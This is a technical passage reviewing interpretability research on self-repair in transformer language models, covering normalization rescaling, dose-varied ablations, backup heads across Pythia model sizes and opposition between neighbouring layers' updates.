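Some of this compensation requires no response from any later layer. If S′ is the normalization's divisor after the removal, and attention and the MLPs don't respond, then

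change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the direct effect.

A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the residual stream. Removing such a head shortens the stream, so the normalization's divisor falls from S to S′ and whatever remains is scaled up. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit of 15, removing it leaves 14.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, normalization raises this to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21 and the 2 per cent change in scale compensates for 58 per cent of the loss.

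In each layer of Pythia-160M, attention and the MLP read the same input, so only the final normalization comes after a head in the last layer and could compensate for its removal. Even so, setting the output of one such head to zero raised the correct token's logit in some cases.

On average across many layers, Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect to this change of scale. The figure is rough because they used only the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, and they clipped each token's share to between 0 and 100 per cent before averaging. Clipping makes two tokens at −30 and 60 per cent average 30 per cent instead of 15. Elsewhere they describe the 30 per cent as a share of self-repair, which would be a smaller amount wherever repair is incomplete. In either case, no layer has moved the perturbed state back toward the original,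 so the rescaling is not contraction.

Individual MLP neurons account for another part of the compensation. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the two together contribute 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure". In Llama-7B, they removed a head in layer 30 and found that a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons involved differed between prompts, and they doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

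### Varying a component's strength

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that deleting a component shows its effect at only two strengths, normal and removed. Deletion therefore can't distinguish a later unit that switches on when something is missing from one that always responds in proportion. To tell them apart, they varied the component's strength in steps.

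Their models were Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all in instruction-tuned versions, and the task was to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, the "core", carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take a true and a false statement that differ in one detail, and record the core neuron's activation on each. Call the activation a on the statement being tested and a′ on its partner.
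2. Compute the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2.
3. Set the neuron to m + λ(a − a′)/2. The number λ is the dose. At 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it no longer separates true from false, and at −1 it takes the partner's value.
4. At each dose, measure how much a later unit supports the correct verdict. To do this, replace the unit's activation with its activation on the partner statement, where the core receives the mirrored dose, and record how far the gap between the "true" and "false" logits falls.

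Between doses of −1 and 1, a later unit's contribution E to the verdict is close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope γ a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. They had selected units that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio may not hold for the rest of the network.

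For example, one neuron in the last layer of Qwen follows a line of roughly −1.79 − 1.16λ. It lowers the correct verdict by 2.95 logits in the intact model (λ = 1) and by 1.79 with a neutral core (λ = 0). A researcher who only deleted the core's signal would see the neuron "compensate" by 1.16 logits, even though it lowers the correct verdict in both cases.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 small on a standard test in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Two heads in layer 9 copy the name to the output. Ahmad and colleagues varied both and measured ten later heads from a previously published circuit. Seven showed a reliable linear response, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope belonged to a head in layer 10 that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Earlier researchers had labelled five of the others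 backups.

#### Where zero and mean ablation land

Every way of disabling the core amounts to a dose, which the researcher usually doesn't choose. Setting the neuron to a value v gives

λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′).

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement is then a dose of −5, which takes it far below the false statement's value. Setting it to zero on the false statement is a dose of +5, which exaggerates the signal that the researcher meant to remove.

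Replacing the activation with its average is safer, but it has the same problem when a pair differs only slightly. If the activations are 5.6 and 5.2 and the average over all statements is 5, the dose is −2, which is outside the range from −1 to 1 spanned by the pair, even though 5 is an ordinary value for the neuron. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of one copying head gave a dose outside this range for 40 per cent of pairs, compared with 8 per cent for the other head. Rushing and Nanda warn more broadly that ablations can create combinations of activations that no text would produce, and that some self-repair may be an uninteresting consequence of this.

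#### Does anything detect damage?

A unit that switched on in response to damage would stay flat over some range of doses and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9 per cent of a unit's full range, which makes such a switch unlikely for the units they measured. They conclude that the opposition is a fixed property of the intact model and that deletion only releases it.

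The evidence for self-repair in general is weaker. Simple interpolation between neighboring doses predicted the held-out results better than the straight lines did, so the responses are slightly curved, and they level off beyond a dose of −1. No dose was above 1, so the experiment doesn't show how the units respond to a core that is stronger than normal. A unit with a negative slope may still contribute positively to the answer in the intact model, because its constant term may be positive and outweigh the slope. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with almost no response in the intact model could activate only after a deletion.

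Renormalization explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the three strong counterweights for which its share was calculated. This doesn't contradict the 30 per cent reported by Rushing and Nanda, because deleting a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas changing the dose replaces one signal with another and may even increase the norm.

### Contraction without repair

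Standing opposition can be contraction even though it repairs nothing. Suppose a head writes an amount c along some direction, and a later layer always responds by writing −0.4c along the same direction, leaving 0.6c. If c is 2.0, the intact model ends up with 1.2, and removing the head leaves 0. The loss is 1.2 against a direct effect of 2.0, as in the example at the start, but the later layer has not restored any of what the head wrote.

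Any change in c shrinks in the same way. Raising c from 2.0 to 3.0 raises the sum from 1.2 to 1.8, so a perturbation of 1.0 shrinks to 0.6. The growth factor r along this direction is 0.6, which is local contraction. Genuine repair would move the sum back toward its original value of 1.2, which would require information about that value.

Rushing and Nanda found some evidence that heads can also counteract added signals. They multiplied the output of a layer 21 head in GPT-2 Medium by three and added it to the residual stream that the same head reads. The head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added. Other heads reinforced their own signal instead.

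The slopes in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* are in logits per unit of dose, so they are not growth factors. The slope of −0.89 for the layer-10 head in GPT-2 small therefore does not mean that the head cancels 89 per cent of the signal. To get a growth factor, one would have to divide the slope by the core's own contribution per unit of dose.

Contraction along one direction is weak evidence about how a whole perturbation changes. If a layer shrinks 100 of 4,096 perpendicular directions to 0.6 of their size and leaves the others alone, random noise loses only 0.8 per cent of its length. The later layers' response may also add drift in other directions, as with the concept vectors that Hahami and colleagues injected, so the whole perturbation can grow even though the logit shows 40 per cent compensation.

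### Backup heads and model size

Some heads seem to matter mainly after other heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by how much their removal matters. This ranking barely distinguishes the eight documented backup heads from the others in the intact model (AUROC 0.60), but distinguishes them well once the primary heads are removed (AUROC 0.94). The backup heads could be switching on when the primary heads are removed, or their effect could be a linear function of the primary heads' output, with a constant term and slope that happen to cancel at the normal output level.

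Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the release of suppression separately from the response of all other components. Using the same kind of name-completion task, they disabled the heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models. They aimed for a similar direct loss in each model, then measured what offset it. All figures are in logits and rounded.

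| Model | Direct loss | Weaker suppression | Backup response | Normalization | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models fully offset the loss, but in the largest model 68 per cent of it reached the output. Suppression heads subtract about 25 per cent of the normal margin between the two names in the 410M model but only about 5 per cent in the 12B model, so the 12B model has less suppression to release.

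The backup response is harder to explain as release. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from what the backup heads read directly, and the backup heads hardly responded, so they respond mainly to changes elsewhere in the network. This is still compatible with a linear response, because the slopes of Ahmad and colleagues include indirect routes, but it doesn't fit the simple account that each backup head reads the missing signal and opposes it. The experiment didn't vary how much of the output was removed, so it can't show whether the response is proportional or switched on.

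A small net response can also include larger responses that offset each other. Holding the main backup heads of the 12B model at their normal output raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, although the net response of all remaining attention heads outside the suppression group had been only 0.07.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) seems to show the opposite trend with model size. Disabling the five main induction heads, which continue repeated text, removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the benefit from repetition, and the loss was smallest in GPT-2 Medium and Large. But five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, and other heads may already have been doing the same work before these were disabled. A small total loss shows compensation only if the expected direct loss was larger.

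### Opposition beyond the output

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the full updates of neighboring layers in intact models, whereas the experiments described so far track the logits of a few tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's update tends to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Updates from layers further apart do not oppose each other on average. The effect is absent early in training and develops during pretraining.

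The updates of two layers could have a negative cosine even if the later layer weren't responding to the earlier one, because the two might tend to write in opposite directions anyway. To test for a response, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's update and found that the next layer's opposition varied roughly in proportion. They suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit.

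*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) tested this interpretation by replacing the previous layer's update with other vectors of the same length. In the nine models where neighboring layers opposed each other in this test, the next layer damped the real update only 1.11 to 1.26 times as strongly as a random direction. In seven models, the MLP also damped the parts of the update that raised the model's loss at nearly the same rate as the parts that lowered it.

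They trace most of the damping to slightly negative gate values in the MLP. Each neuron in these models multiplies its input by a gate, and the usual gate functions dip slightly below zero when the gate is closed. A closed neuron with a gate value of −0.2 passes on −0.2 times its input, so if its output weights point in the same direction as its input weights, its output opposes its input. Setting these negative values to zero in a single MLP moved the cosine similarity between the two layers' updates from −0.18 to −0.03 in one test and from −0.22 to +0.03 in another.

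This is the best evidence that opposition extends beyond a few output directions. The average damping of a random direction equals −tr(M)/d, so the evidence also bears on the trace term, which the MLP's gain does not determine. If the damping is 0.2, the average of r² is 1 − 0.4 + ‖M‖_F²/d, so random noise shrinks if the MLP's whole response is typically shorter than about 63 per cent of the noise. The damping alone doesn't show whether this condition holds, because it measures only the part of the response along the perturbation.

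Patrawala and colleagues found the opposition strongest in the first two thirds of the network, so it is not concentrated in late layers. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested pairs of layers between one eighth and five eighths of the way through the network, or pairs starting at layers 4 to 19 in a 32-layer model.

Compensation for lost logits appears in late layers, as the erasing MLPs in Chinchilla show, but the method makes it easier to find there because direct effects on the logits are easiest to measure close to the output. Ahmad and colleagues avoid that measure, but their core neurons are between layers 18 and 33, so any compensation they could find had to come from later layers. Repeating Dam and Gopalakrishnan's replacement test in the last third of the same models would show whether late layers also damp arbitrary perturbations.
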